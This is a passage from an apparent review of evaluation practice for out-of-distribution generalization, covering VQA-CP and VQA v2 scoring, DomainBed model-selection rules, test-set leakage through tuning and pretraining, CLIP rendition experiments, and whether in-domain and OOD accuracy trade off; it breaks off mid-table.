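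Retraining doesn't hide every kind of loss of in-domain accuracy. After retraining, Learned-Mixin scores 63.26% on VQA v2, while Learned-Mixin+H, a variant with an extra term in the training objective, scores 56.35%. The extra term raises OOD accuracy from 48.78% to 52.01% but lowers the retrained in-domain score by about 7 points.

Blocking a model's top answer, a crude trick, also looks bad after retraining. It lowers the score by 33.8 points on the held-out data and by 28.1 points on VQA v2. Blocking discards the model's best answer whether that answer came from the wording of the question or from the picture, so it does nearly as much damage on balanced data. The random-image penalty mainly affects preferences that a model learns from wording, which are weaker when the training answers are balanced.

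Retraining removes most of the loss that depends on imbalance, so a small loss after retraining is weak evidence that a method does no harm, though a large loss is still good evidence that it does.

### The case for testing on VQA v2

Researchers had a sensible reason for the practice. VQA v2 was the standard dataset for the task, so a score on it let readers compare a new method with the many models already tested on it. A score on a private sample of VQA-CP's training questions is much harder to compare with other results.

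Another defense of the practice is that it checks whether the method does harm. Engineers often don't know how biased their data are. If they apply a debiasing method as a precaution and the data turn out to be balanced, they don't want the method to reduce performance. Training on VQA v2 tests this directly, and Learned-Mixin+H does badly on that test.

These are good reasons to run the experiment, but the retrained copy's score measures how the method performs when there is less bias to correct. It is not an in-domain score for the model tested out of distribution. That model learned from imbalanced data, so its in-domain score must come from imbalanced data too.

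Teney, Kafle and colleagues recommend that researchers evaluate the same model, with the same training and hyperparameters, on both in-domain and out-of-distribution data. For the in-domain test, they suggest holding out 8,000 random examples from VQA-CP's training set, which is less than 2% of it. Three earlier papers had already done this, so some comparable results existed. Researchers can still report VQA v2 accuracy in a separate column if they label it as the score of another model.

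### When a second model is the right tool

Some questions do require another model. When accuracy falls from 90% on familiar data to 70% on shifted data, the model may generalize poorly to the shift, or the new examples may be harder. Koh and colleagues faced this problem when they built WILDS. One of its tasks is to find heads of wheat in photographs, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are harder to pick out. A model might therefore be less accurate on the North American images even if it had been trained only on images from there.

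To separate the two explanations, one can keep the test images fixed and change the training data. If a model that has trained on images from the target region scores much higher on the same test, the images can't be too hard in themselves, and the difference is a measure of what the shift costs. Koh and colleagues describe five ways to obtain an in-domain figure for comparison with an OOD score:

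| Comparison | Training data | Test data | Same model as in the OOD test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Target distribution | Target distribution | No |
| Mixed-to-test | Mixture of original and target distributions | Target distribution | No |
| Train-to-train | Original training distribution | Held-out examples from the training distribution | Yes |
| Average | Original training distribution | All subgroups together, instead of the worst one | Yes |
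| Random split | Random part of all the data pooled together | Another random part of the same pool | No |

Test-to-test is the cleanest way to isolate the shift, but a fair comparison needs as much training data from the target distribution as from the original one. None of the WILDS datasets had enough, so the researchers never used it. For four of the ten datasets, they used mixed-to-test, which trains a model on data from both distributions. On the wheat task, the mixed model scored 63.3% on the target images and the ordinary model scored 49.6%, so the shift accounts for about 14 points. The true effect could be larger, because the mixed model had to learn both regions at once and might have scored higher if trained on the target region alone.

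Teney, Kafle and colleagues recommend the train-to-train comparison for VQA-CP. It needs no target data for training and no second model, but it doesn't control for difficulty. In WILDS it works best where the builders randomly assigned many data sources, such as the cameras in the wildlife dataset, to training and test, because neither set should then be harder on average. A model for that dataset had a macro F1 of 47.0 on new photographs from the training cameras and 31.0 on photographs from other cameras. (Macro F1 gives rare species the same weight as common ones.) On the tumour dataset the same comparison gives 93.2% and 70.3%, but that dataset covers only five hospitals, so some of the gap could reflect harder slides.

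The usual VQA-CP comparison changes both the model and the test data, whereas mixed-to-test changes only the model and train-to-train changes only the test data. If a method scores 55% on VQA-CP and 57% on VQA v2, the difference could come from the shift, the difficulty of the questions, or how the method behaves on balanced training data, and readers can't separate these causes using the two scores alone.

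A WILDS-style second model could still be useful for VQA-CP. The ordinary network's accuracy falls from 64.73% on held-out questions to 38.82% on the test set, but these figures don't show how much of the fall is due to harder questions. Training a network on a mixture that includes some of the test questions, and testing it on the rest, would give an estimate. An existing VQA v2 model wouldn't work, because VQA-CP reshuffles VQA v2's questions and the model would have been trained on many of the test questions.

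### A method that aims to serve both distributions

The difference between the two in-domain scores matters most for papers that claim to have avoided the trade-off. *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering* (Niu and Zhang, 2021) proposes IntroD, a method meant to keep the OOD accuracy of earlier debiasing methods while "sacrificing little or even achieving better" in-domain accuracy compared with models with no debiasing.

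IntroD starts from an existing debiasing method, which serves as a teacher. For each training question the teacher makes one prediction that includes the effect of the bias and one that leaves it out. A new model, the student, then learns from a blend of the annotators' answer and the debiased prediction. The weight on the annotators' answer is

w = s_debiased / (s_biased + s_debiased),

where each s measures how well that prediction matches the correct answer. If the teacher gets a question right only with the help of the bias, w is small and the student learns mostly from the debiased prediction.

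Niu and Zhang plotted these weights for both training sets, giving direct evidence that a debiasing method behaves differently on each. With one teacher, w was below 0.05 for 9.6% of the examples in VQA-CP and 0.4% of those in VQA v2. Corrections this extreme were therefore 24 times as common in VQA-CP, the training set used for the OOD score.

For their main results, Niu and Zhang followed the usual practice of taking VQA v2 scores from separately trained models. For one teacher, they explain that they used a published model on VQA-CP and had to train their own on VQA v2. They measured the trade-off between in-domain and OOD accuracy with the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2ab/(a + b), so each mean combines the scores of two different models.

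They also followed the recommendation to hold out 8,000 VQA-CP training examples, and reported in-domain accuracy on them for three of the teachers. In the table below, CSS is a version of Learned-Mixin+H that adds artificial training examples, and CF-VQA subtracts the estimated effect of the question alone.

| Method | OOD accuracy (VQA-CP test) | Held-out in-domain accuracy (VQA-CP) | Accuracy of the retrained copy (VQA v2) |
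|---|---|---|---|
| Learned-Mixin+H | 52.01% | 58.38% | 56.35% |
| Learned-Mixin+H with IntroD | 51.31% | 63.68% | 62.05% |
| CSS | 58.95% | 53.89% | 56.98% |
| CSS with IntroD | 60.17% | 58.63% | 62.57% |
| CF-VQA | 55.05% | 57.86% | 60.94% |
| CF-VQA with IntroD | 55.17% | 59.96% | 63.40% |

The rows for CSS and Learned-Mixin+H repeat the earlier finding with different methods and a different research group. CSS scores 6.9 points higher than Learned-Mixin+H in OOD accuracy and, when both are retrained, 0.6 points higher on VQA v2. On held-out data, however, CSS scores 4.5 points lower, a loss that doesn't appear in the last column.

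The held-out scores support part of Niu and Zhang's claim. IntroD improves in-domain accuracy for all three teachers, by 2.1 to 5.3 points. OOD accuracy stays about the same or rises slightly, except with Learned-Mixin+H, where it falls by 0.7 points. The size of the remaining trade-off is less certain. Niu and Zhang write that CSS with IntroD is the only combination to exceed 60% both in-domain and OOD, but this relies on its in-domain score of 62.57% on VQA v2. Its score on held-out data is 58.63%, which would lower the harmonic mean from 61.35 to 59.4.

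The comparison with undebiased models is harder to check, because the held-out results don't include an undebiased model. Teney, Kafle and colleagues had measured 64.73% for an undebiased network of the same design as the one CSS builds on. Against that baseline, CSS with IntroD would lose about 6 points, compared with less than one point on VQA v2. This is only a rough indication, because the two groups each used their own code and may have held out different questions.

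Niu and Zhang's experiment on SQuAD, the text-based question set, provides much stronger evidence for the method. They trained models on questions whose answers are all in the first sentence of the passage, then tested each model on new questions of the same kind and on questions whose answers appear later in the passage. Here each method's two scores came from the same model, and the comparison included the undebiased network. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched exactly.

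| Model | In-domain (answer in first sentence) | OOD (answer elsewhere) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, no debiasing | 77.87% | 10.95% |
| BERT with Learned-Mixin | 77.18% | 71.31% |
| BERT with Learned-Mixin and IntroD | 79.21% | 72.14% |

On this shift, IntroD gains 61 points out of distribution without any loss in-domain. Niu and Zhang also trained the same three models on the full, unbiased SQuAD training set, where the models scored 81.32%, 81.12% and 81.39%. This is the no-harm check that defenders of VQA v2 are referring to. Niu and Zhang report it as a separate experiment, so readers can't mistake these scores for the in-domain accuracy of the biased models.

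### VQA-CP papers from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still report VQA-CP and VQA v2 scores together. *QIRL* (2025) evaluates on both. *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) labels VQA v2 "IID" and VQA-CP "OOD", and cites results on both as evidence that its method improves generalization under different distributions. These labels don't identify the model that produced each score. Two other recent papers show how much this can matter, though a handful of examples can't establish how common retraining before the in-domain test is now.

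In *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report 60.23% on VQA-CP and 63.93% on VQA v2, compared with 39.94% and 63.48% for an ordinary network. They conclude that their debiasing does not compromise performance on balanced data and may improve it. They don't state which copy of the model produced the VQA v2 score, and none of their tables gives a held-out in-domain score for VQA-CP.

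The score probably comes from a retrained copy, because many of VQA v2's validation questions are in VQA-CP's training set, and a VQA-CP model would have seen them before the test. If so, the score supports the conclusion about balanced data but doesn't show how much accuracy the method loses on the imbalanced data that the VQA-CP model learned from. The random-image penalty at λ = 5 also seemed to reduce accuracy very little on VQA v2.

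The same paper shows that readers can easily lose track of what a retrained score means. In a table of earlier methods, Li and colleagues list the random-image penalty with an accuracy of 57.24% on the test set of VQA-CP v1, the older version of the benchmark. This is the accuracy of the λ = 12 copy after retraining on VQA v2, and the scores for yes/no and number questions match too. The table presents an in-domain result from a balanced dataset as an OOD result on a dataset that Teney, Kafle and colleagues did not use in those experiments.

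Zhao and Jiang (2026), in *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias*, are more open about the in-domain loss. Their method scores 61.94% on VQA-CP and 58.05% on VQA v2, against 39.94% and 63.48% for the ordinary network. They point out the 5.4-point loss on VQA v2 themselves and argue that a paper should gain credit for disclosing such losses. Their main text doesn't state whether the model tested on VQA v2 was trained on VQA-CP or retrained on VQA v2 either, and it reports no held-out in-domain score. They explain the loss partly by saying that the method undertrains common answers when it learns from in-domain datasets, which suggests that they tested a copy trained on VQA v2. If so, the in-domain loss of the model trained on VQA-CP is unknown and could well be larger than 5.4 points.

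They also report a smaller loss, 1.4 points, when they apply the method to LXMERT, which has more extensive pretraining. They attribute this to better features that depend less on spurious patterns. The explanation is plausible, but showing that the loss is also smaller on imbalanced data would require a held-out test.

Zhao and Jiang add that many authors avoid showing their loss on VQA v2, and they point to their comparison table, where 7 of the 17 rows for other groups' methods have no VQA v2 score. But a blank does not prove that a score was hidden. One of the seven rows is for the method RUBi, and papers by Teney, Kafle and colleagues and by Li and colleagues both list its VQA v2 accuracy as 61.16%.

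## How does information about the test set get into the reported score?

Researchers choose a model from many candidates, and its OOD score depends on the data they use to choose it, even when a paper reports in-domain and OOD scores from the same model. Validation data from the test distribution give them information about the shift that the benchmark is meant to withhold. Using validation data from the training distribution avoids this, but those data don't reflect the shift. Information about the test set can also reach a model through extra labels or pretraining on data that resemble the test set.

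### Why tuning on the test set does more damage under a shift

Tuning on the test set is bad practice anywhere in machine learning, but with a random split it usually raises the score only slightly. For example, training and test questions in VQA v2 follow the same distribution, and accuracy there was highest without the random-image penalty from the VQA-CP experiments. Tuning on either validation data or the test set would therefore lead to the same choice, λ = 0.

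On VQA-CP, a researcher who chooses λ using held-out in-domain questions would pick 0, while one who uses the test set would pick 12. Using the test labels to choose λ raises OOD accuracy by more than 16 points, even though the model never trains on a test question.

Information about the test set can also enter the score through the choice of when to stop training. Random guesses can beat a trained model on some VQA-CP questions, so a model may score highest before training or early in it, as *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* points out. Someone who checks the test score after every epoch can stop training at that point.

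Most researchers who used VQA-CP did both kinds of tuning on its test set. The benchmark has no validation set, and the test set was used in its place for almost all methods. Some researchers recognized the problem but replied that no OOD validation set existed. In a few papers, researchers instead held out examples from the training set and reported that these worked well enough for tuning or early stopping, even though accuracy on such examples can't predict OOD accuracy.

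Teney, Kafle and colleagues also noticed a less obvious leak. Two VQA-CP methods learn from records of which parts of an image people attended to when they answered a question. These records cover only some of the training questions, and the answers to those questions happen to be distributed more like the answers in the test set than those in the full training set. As far as the researchers knew in 2020, nobody had measured how much the two methods gained from this similarity.

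### DomainBed

Domain generalization, the field that trains models on several domains and tests them on a new one, had a similar problem. Papers differed in their datasets, networks and selection rules, and some omitted how they had chosen their hyperparameters. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, software that runs every method under the same conditions. They used the first release to compare ordinary training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM) with eight specialised algorithms on seven image datasets. Two of the datasets contain handwritten digits, rotated in one and coloured in the other. The rest are PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet.

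For each algorithm and each held-out test domain, they drew 20 random hyperparameter settings. They then repeated the whole study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, because a method can win simply by having a lucky search. This took 45,900 trained networks. They compared three selection rules:

1. Training-domain validation sets aside 20% of each training domain, pools these examples and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the training and test domains are similar.
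2. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains several models with the same setting, each without one of the training domains, and tests each on the domain it missed. The setting with the best average wins, and a new model trains with it on all the training domains. The assumption here is that the test domain is one more draw from the same population of domains.
3. Oracle selection picks the model with the highest accuracy on validation examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed one look per setting, at the end of training, so nobody could use the test domain to decide when to stop.

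The table gives OOD accuracy averaged over the seven datasets.

| Selection rule | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Worst specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 65.5% (DRO) |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 61.1% (C-DANN) |
| Oracle selection | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 68.2% (DANN) |

Within each row, no specialised method beats ordinary training by more than a point. But if a paper compared across rows, using oracle selection for its own method and training-domain validation for its ordinary baseline, any of the eight methods would appear to win by 1.2 to 2.4 points.

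Colored MNIST, the dataset of tinted digits, shows how large this effect can be. The link between colour and label changes from one domain to the next. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features that support the same classifier in every training domain. With training-domain validation, IRM scores 51.8% on this dataset and ordinary training scores 52.0%. With oracle selection, the scores are 70.2% and 58.5%. IRM's search therefore produced models that handled the change in colour much better, but neither selection rule that avoids test data picked them. A paper could truthfully report that IRM is 18 points better than ordinary training if only IRM uses oracle selection, 12 points better if both do, or no better if neither does.

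Colored MNIST also accounts for most of the poor results of leave-one-domain-out validation. On that dataset, ordinary training scores 52.0% with training-domain validation and 34.2% with leave-one-domain-out validation. On the other six datasets, the average drop is only 0.8 points.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept oracle selection as a stopgap for methods that don't yet have a selection rule, but not as a valid way to run a benchmark. Researchers who use it should label the results as oracle results, state how they limited access to the test domain, and not compare the results with baselines tuned without that access. Without a limit, they note, a researcher could train on the test domain. They also suggest adding random noise to each accuracy figure before the researcher sees it, a technique from data privacy that makes it safer to reuse a validation set.

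Ordinary training in DomainBed also beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list for four datasets. On PACS, for instance, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They credit a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and careful tuning, and they acknowledge that other methods might improve with the same changes. Some of the earlier progress may therefore have come from comparison with weak baselines.

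### What later work found

DomainBed removes much, but not all, of the freedom to tune on test data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers still choose the range of hyperparameters to search and can narrow it after seeing test results. The protocol also picks a separate model for each test domain, whereas a deployed model would have to handle many new domains with one set of hyperparameters.

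One remedy is to require a single model to serve several test domains at once. In tests on two datasets with six domains each, oracle selection for one test domain at a time raised average accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points over ordinary validation. These gains shrank by 35% to 79% when one model had to serve three test domains. The remedy needs datasets with many domains, but four of the DomainBed datasets have only four domains each.

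Another possible remedy is a validation set with a shift of its own. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, tried this for models that must recognize familiar concepts in unfamiliar combinations. A model might train on yellow apples and green bananas, for example, and then have to recognize a green apple. They compared three scores for choosing a model:

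- accuracy on a random 10% of the training data, which contains only familiar combinations
- accuracy on one combination withheld from training
- a weighted score, equal to the in-domain accuracy plus a tenth of (accuracy on the withheld combination − 100), so that a 10-point drop on the withheld combination costs one point

For each training run, they measured how far the chosen model's test accuracy fell below the highest test accuracy reached during the run. Choosing by in-domain accuracy gave the smallest average gap, at 9.26 points. The weighted score came next, and the withheld combination gave the largest gap, at 9.97 points.

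The difference between 9.26 and 9.97 is small, and a single withheld combination represents little of what the test set contains. Still, the result agrees with DomainBed, where training-domain validation also beat the rule that imitates a shift. Neither result shows that in-domain selection is a good rule. Nine points is a large loss, though part of it is due to noise, because the highest of many noisy test scores overstates what any model can reliably do. In-domain selection can also discard the most robust candidates when models with higher in-domain accuracy have lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

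### Subgroup labels in the validation set

Some methods are meant to improve accuracy on the worst-off subgroup without anyone having to label subgroups, such as photographs of blond men. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains an ordinary model briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and then trains a new model on data in which those examples appear many times. The first model is expected to rely on the spurious feature because it is trained only briefly, so the examples it gets wrong should be those where that feature is misleading.

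Subgroup labels re-enter the process when researchers use them to choose the model. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA (the celebrity photographs) and two text datasets. They tried 50 combinations of hyperparameters for each method and dataset. They first chose the combination and epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires subgroup labels for that set. They then chose by average validation accuracy, which doesn't. The table shows five of the methods, with worst-group accuracy on the test sets averaged over the four datasets. The last column is calculated from the losses they report.

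| Method | Subgroup labels in training? | Chosen with subgroup labels | Chosen without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Sampling each class equally often | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Cutting every subgroup to the size of the smallest | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO (extra weight on subgroups with high error) | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

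All seven methods scored between 10.4 and 24.4 points lower when models were selected without subgroup labels. The labels helped more in validation than in training. Ordinary training with labels only in the validation set reached 73.5%, well above group DRO with labels only in the training set. Just Train Twice scored slightly higher than ordinary training when both had validation labels, but 3.5 points lower when neither did.

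Average accuracy is a poor guide here because the worst-off subgroup is often too small to affect it much, as with the rarest group in Waterbirds. In CelebA, blond men make up less than 1% of the training images.

Yu and colleagues argue that selecting models by worst-group validation accuracy should count as oracle selection, at least for methods advertised as needing no subgroup information. The argument for allowing it is that labelling a validation set takes far less work than labelling a training set, and an engineer who knows which subgroup is at risk could reasonably do it. That engineer would still need to know which subgroups to label, so testing a method this way shows only that it works without subgroup labels in training. A fair baseline would get the same validation labels. In this comparison, sampling each class equally often beat Just Train Twice by 2.1 points on average, with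 two fewer hyperparameters to tune.

### Pretraining as a second leak

Most models in domain generalization start from a network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, so a benchmark that holds out photographs as its "unseen" domain may be testing them on a kind of image they were already trained on.

Yu and colleagues looked for this leak by training the same pretrained network in two ways. Linear probing updates only the last layer and keeps the pretrained features fixed. Fine-tuning updates the whole network, so it learns more from the training domains. If a good test score came mainly from those domains, fine-tuning should score higher than linear probing.

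On PACS, fine-tuning beat linear probing by 77.1% to 45.9% when the test domain was sketches. When the test domain was photographs, linear probing was about level with fine-tuning, at 97.7% to 97.4%. On Office-Home, which has pictures of everyday objects in four styles, linear probing had the higher average, 67.9% to 65.5%. In most cases, the more closely a test domain resembled ImageNet, the better linear probing did relative to fine-tuning.

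Yu and colleagues recommend training from scratch or starting from self-supervised weights, which a network learns from images without labels. With a self-supervised method called MoCo-v2, linear probing on Office-Home drops to 43.4% and fine-tuning to 57.3%, so fine-tuning again scores higher. They read this as a sign of less leakage. It could also mean the features are weaker, since with another self-supervised method, SimCLR, linear probing reaches only 11.8%. The network was also still trained on ImageNet's photographs, though without their labels.

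They then reran ten algorithms with self-supervised weights and, on the two largest datasets, with two test domains at a time. The first row below gives average accuracy over five datasets. The other rows give each method's difference from ordinary training, in points.

| Method | Supervised weights, DomainBed protocol | MoCo-v2 weights, revised protocol | MoCo-v3 weights and a larger network, revised protocol |
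|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.6% | 65.7% | 71.8% |
| SWAD | +3.3 | +3.3 | +2.0 |
| CORAL | +1.3 | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| RSC | −0.6 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| Fishr | +0.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| SagNet | +0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

SWAD, which looks for solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the error, stays ahead in every column. DomainBed's original finding that no method clearly beats ordinary training is therefore out of date. The newer result doesn't seem to depend on the leak.

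The changes in ranking are weaker evidence than they appear. Fishr falls from third to eighth with MoCo-v2, but its difference from ordinary training changes by less than a point. MMD rises from tenth to fifth, but Yu and colleagues had also changed the range of one of its hyperparameters because its training loss did not fall. RSC's gain of 2.2 points with MoCo-v2 is stronger evidence, although most of it disappears with the larger network. Yu and colleagues also searched fewer settings under the revised protocol, training 12 models for each case instead of 60.

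A practical objection to this recommendation is that engineers use the strongest pretrained model they can get, so a ranking made with weaker weights may not help them choose a method. Yu and colleagues accept this for anyone who only wants high test accuracy. Their protocol is meant for finding out what an algorithm learns from its training domains, and a paper that makes claims about this needs to name the pretrained weights it used.

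### When the training set is most of the web

Training on web-scale data makes it harder to know what a model has not seen. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with their captions, did far better on sketches and paintings than networks trained on ImageNet. But its training images came from across the web, which has many sketches and paintings, so it may have already seen similar images.

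Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and Rusak (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP does well on OOD benchmarks because its training data contained close copies of the test images. They removed images very similar to those in the usual OOD benchmarks from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and retrained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell on some benchmarks but stayed high overall, so near-copies could not explain CLIP's success.

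Removing near-copies of particular sketches leaves millions of other sketches in the data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that at least 6.4% of the earlier study's filtered data were still renditions, its term for sketches, paintings and similar depictions. To remove the whole style, the researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the full collection. With strict thresholds, they obtained 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions.

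They then trained CLIP from scratch on training sets of equal size. The table shows average accuracy on five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training data (57 million images) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.88% | 21.98% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.28% | 40.48% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.62% | 40.66% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by nearly half, but accuracy on photographs hardly changed. The middle row is the most useful control because a random sample also differs from the photographs-only set in other ways, such as containing many more ambiguous images. Adding renditions back to the same pool of photographs was enough to restore the score.

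Several rendition test sets contained at least 5% photographs and had to be cleaned. On the cleaned renditions, the photographs-only model scored 17.81%, compared with 39.58% for the model trained on the random sample. The true effect may be slightly larger. The classifier's threshold allowed about 2% errors on the validation data, so up to about a million of the 57 million "photographs" may be something else.

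These results show that much of CLIP's apparent OOD accuracy on renditions, and much of its advantage over ImageNet models of equal in-domain accuracy, was closer to in-domain accuracy. They don't rule out generalization to a new style. Models that started from more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some of what they learned carried over. The largest training set here had 57 million images, compared with 400 million in the full LAION collection, but the relative loss was stable from 4 million images upward, which is some reason to expect the same at larger sizes.

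An experiment like this needs a training set that researchers can search, filter and reuse. When a language model's developer keeps the training data private, outsiders can't run the experiment or establish that a given test is out of distribution for that model. A low score is still informative. Yu and colleagues cite studies in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4V lost accuracy under distribution shifts despite being trained on very broad data. A high score could come from generalization or from earlier exposure, and the score alone doesn't show which. Writing new test questions after a model's training ends rules out exact copies, but the CLIP experiments suggest that this isn't enough, because a model can gain a lot from other examples of the same kind.

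## Do in-domain accuracy and robustness rise together or trade off?

Choosing a model by its in-domain accuracy does no harm if the models that do best on familiar data also do best on shifted data. One large study found this pattern on many datasets. A second found several patterns, but never one where models that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney and colleagues found that inverse pattern and argued that earlier researchers had missed it because of how they chose their models. Two papers from 2025 focus on the test data. The shifts that cause a trade-off may be missing from it, or averaging may hide their effect.

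### Accuracy on the line

For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to vision transformers. They tested each on held-out in-domain examples and on a shifted test set, then plotted one accuracy against the other. Existing theory limits the gap between the two accuracies to a measure of the distance between the two distributions, so when the distributions are far apart, it allows the gap to be large or small.

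The models fell close to a line when their OOD accuracy was plotted against their in-domain accuracy. The plots use the probit scale, which converts each accuracy to a position on a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The scale spreads out scores near 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line explains.

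| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-rendered objects | Altered lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
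| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The first four fits are very tight, but the last is loose. On CIFAR-10, varying the hyperparameters, the amount of training data or the number of training epochs moved models along the line but not away from it.

Teney and colleagues summarize Mania and Sra's explanation for the linear relationship between in-domain and out-of-distribution accuracy. The relationship appears if each example is about as likely to occur in either distribution, and if a more accurate model rarely fails on examples that a less accurate one gets right. Accuracy gains on one distribution then carry over to the other.

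Miller and colleagues suggested that tracking a single metric might simplify developers' work, though they left open whether raising in-domain accuracy is the best way to improve robustness. They also reported exceptions, including Camelyon17, the tumour dataset in WILDS, where models with 95% in-domain accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital.

### Several patterns but no trade-off

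In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) looked at a wider range of shifts. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks of nine designs, all pretrained on ImageNet, and tested them on 172 in-domain/OOD pairs drawn from 36 datasets. They found a rising line, one of the four patterns they described, on only some of the pairs. The last column gives the causes that Teney and colleagues propose.

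| Pattern | Example | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Clip art to sketches | The shift is mild |
| Vertical line (similar in-domain accuracy, different OOD accuracy) | Sketches to photographs | Several features fit the training data, but some fail on the test data |
| Horizontal line near zero OOD accuracy | Infographics to quick drawings | The shift is too severe for anything to carry over |
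| No clear trend | One wildlife camera location to another | As for the vertical line, but training also reaches varying in-domain accuracy |

OOD accuracy never trended downward as in-domain accuracy rose. Averaged over the datasets, the network design with the lowest in-domain error (10.1%) also had the lowest OOD error (36.4%), and the one with the highest in-domain error (14.5%) had the highest OOD error (44.3%).

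Wenzel and colleagues therefore advise practitioners who want robustness to focus on in-domain accuracy rather than use a smaller model in the hope that it will generalize better. They add that accuracy on a separate OOD dataset, when available, predicts robustness even better. They accept that trade-offs may exist but suspect they are uncommon except on adversarially chosen test sets.

### A worked example with two features

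Suppose a robust feature gives the right answer for 80% of inputs in both distributions. A spurious feature gives the right answer for 95% of in-domain inputs and 10% of OOD inputs. A model follows the spurious feature on a random share p of inputs and the robust feature on the rest. Its accuracy, in percent, is:

in-domain: 80(1 − p) + 95p = 80 + 15p

OOD: 80(1 − p) + 10p = 80 − 70p

A model that ignores the spurious feature scores 80% both in-domain and OOD. One that always follows it scores 95% in-domain and 10% OOD. Following the feature therefore lowers OOD accuracy by about 4.7 points for each point it adds in-domain. Ordinary training optimizes for the in-domain gain without accounting for the OOD drop.

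The same two features can also produce a rising trend if some networks are better than others at using the robust feature. The table shows three networks that get 60%, 70% and 80% of answers right when they use that feature. Each is shown at two values of p, which might represent an earlier and a later point in training.

| Accuracy with the robust feature | In-domain / OOD at p = 0.1 | In-domain / OOD at p = 0.3 |
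|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63.5% / 55% | 70.5% / 45% |
| 70% | 72.5% / 64% | 77.5% / 52% |
| 80% | 81.5% / 73% | 84.5% / 59% |

Both accuracies rise down each column, but OOD accuracy falls as in-domain accuracy rises across each row. The six points together have a correlation of about 0.45, so a study that pools different networks could report that the two accuracies rise together even though every network shows a trade-off.

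Teney and colleagues also prove a theorem about linear regression. In their model, each spurious feature equals the target plus noise, and the amount of noise differs between the two distributions. Adding another spurious feature always lowers the regression's in-domain error, and it raises the OOD error if the feature is unstable enough. In the example above, the spurious feature pointed to the wrong answer OOD, but the theorem shows that a feature can also cause a trade-off just by becoming much noisier, because the regression still uses the weight fitted in-domain. The theorem doesn't establish how often real data behave like this, and Teney and colleagues consider their experiments the more important contribution.

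### The Camelyon17 experiment

Teney and colleagues started with ten networks that the Camelyon17 benchmark's creators had trained with different seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, from ten random starting points and for one to ten epochs each, which gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 classifiers.

They then repeated the process with a method that trains 24 last layers at once and uses a diversity penalty to push them to differ. The penalty is high when two classifiers respond in the same way to small changes in the features. The researchers set its weight to 10 because this gave a wide range of in-domain accuracies. This second set contains 24,000 classifiers.

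They plotted each of the ten networks separately. Among the ordinarily trained classifiers, the random starting point made little difference, but across different numbers of epochs, OOD accuracy fell as in-domain accuracy rose. The differences in in-domain accuracy were small, and for some networks the pattern is visible only in enlarged plots, but the researchers found it for nearly all ten. The diverse classifiers covered a much wider range, which made the decline obvious. Their OOD accuracy first rose with in-domain accuracy, peaked, and then fell.

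To show how an earlier study could have missed this, they redrew the plot using only the ordinary classifiers trained for the full ten epochs, with all ten networks on the same axes. The points formed a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Most of the falling pattern came from differences between epochs, so fixing the number of epochs removed it. Networks with nearly equal in-domain accuracy also differed widely in OOD accuracy, so plotting them together spread the points vertically.

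### Results on five other datasets

The researchers also tested models on five datasets from the OOD literature, which they say they chose without knowing what patterns to expect. They used standard training methods, without the diversity penalty, and recorded in-domain and OOD accuracy after every epoch for each of ten seeds. Four of the five datasets showed some trade-off between the two.

| Dataset | OOD score | Result |
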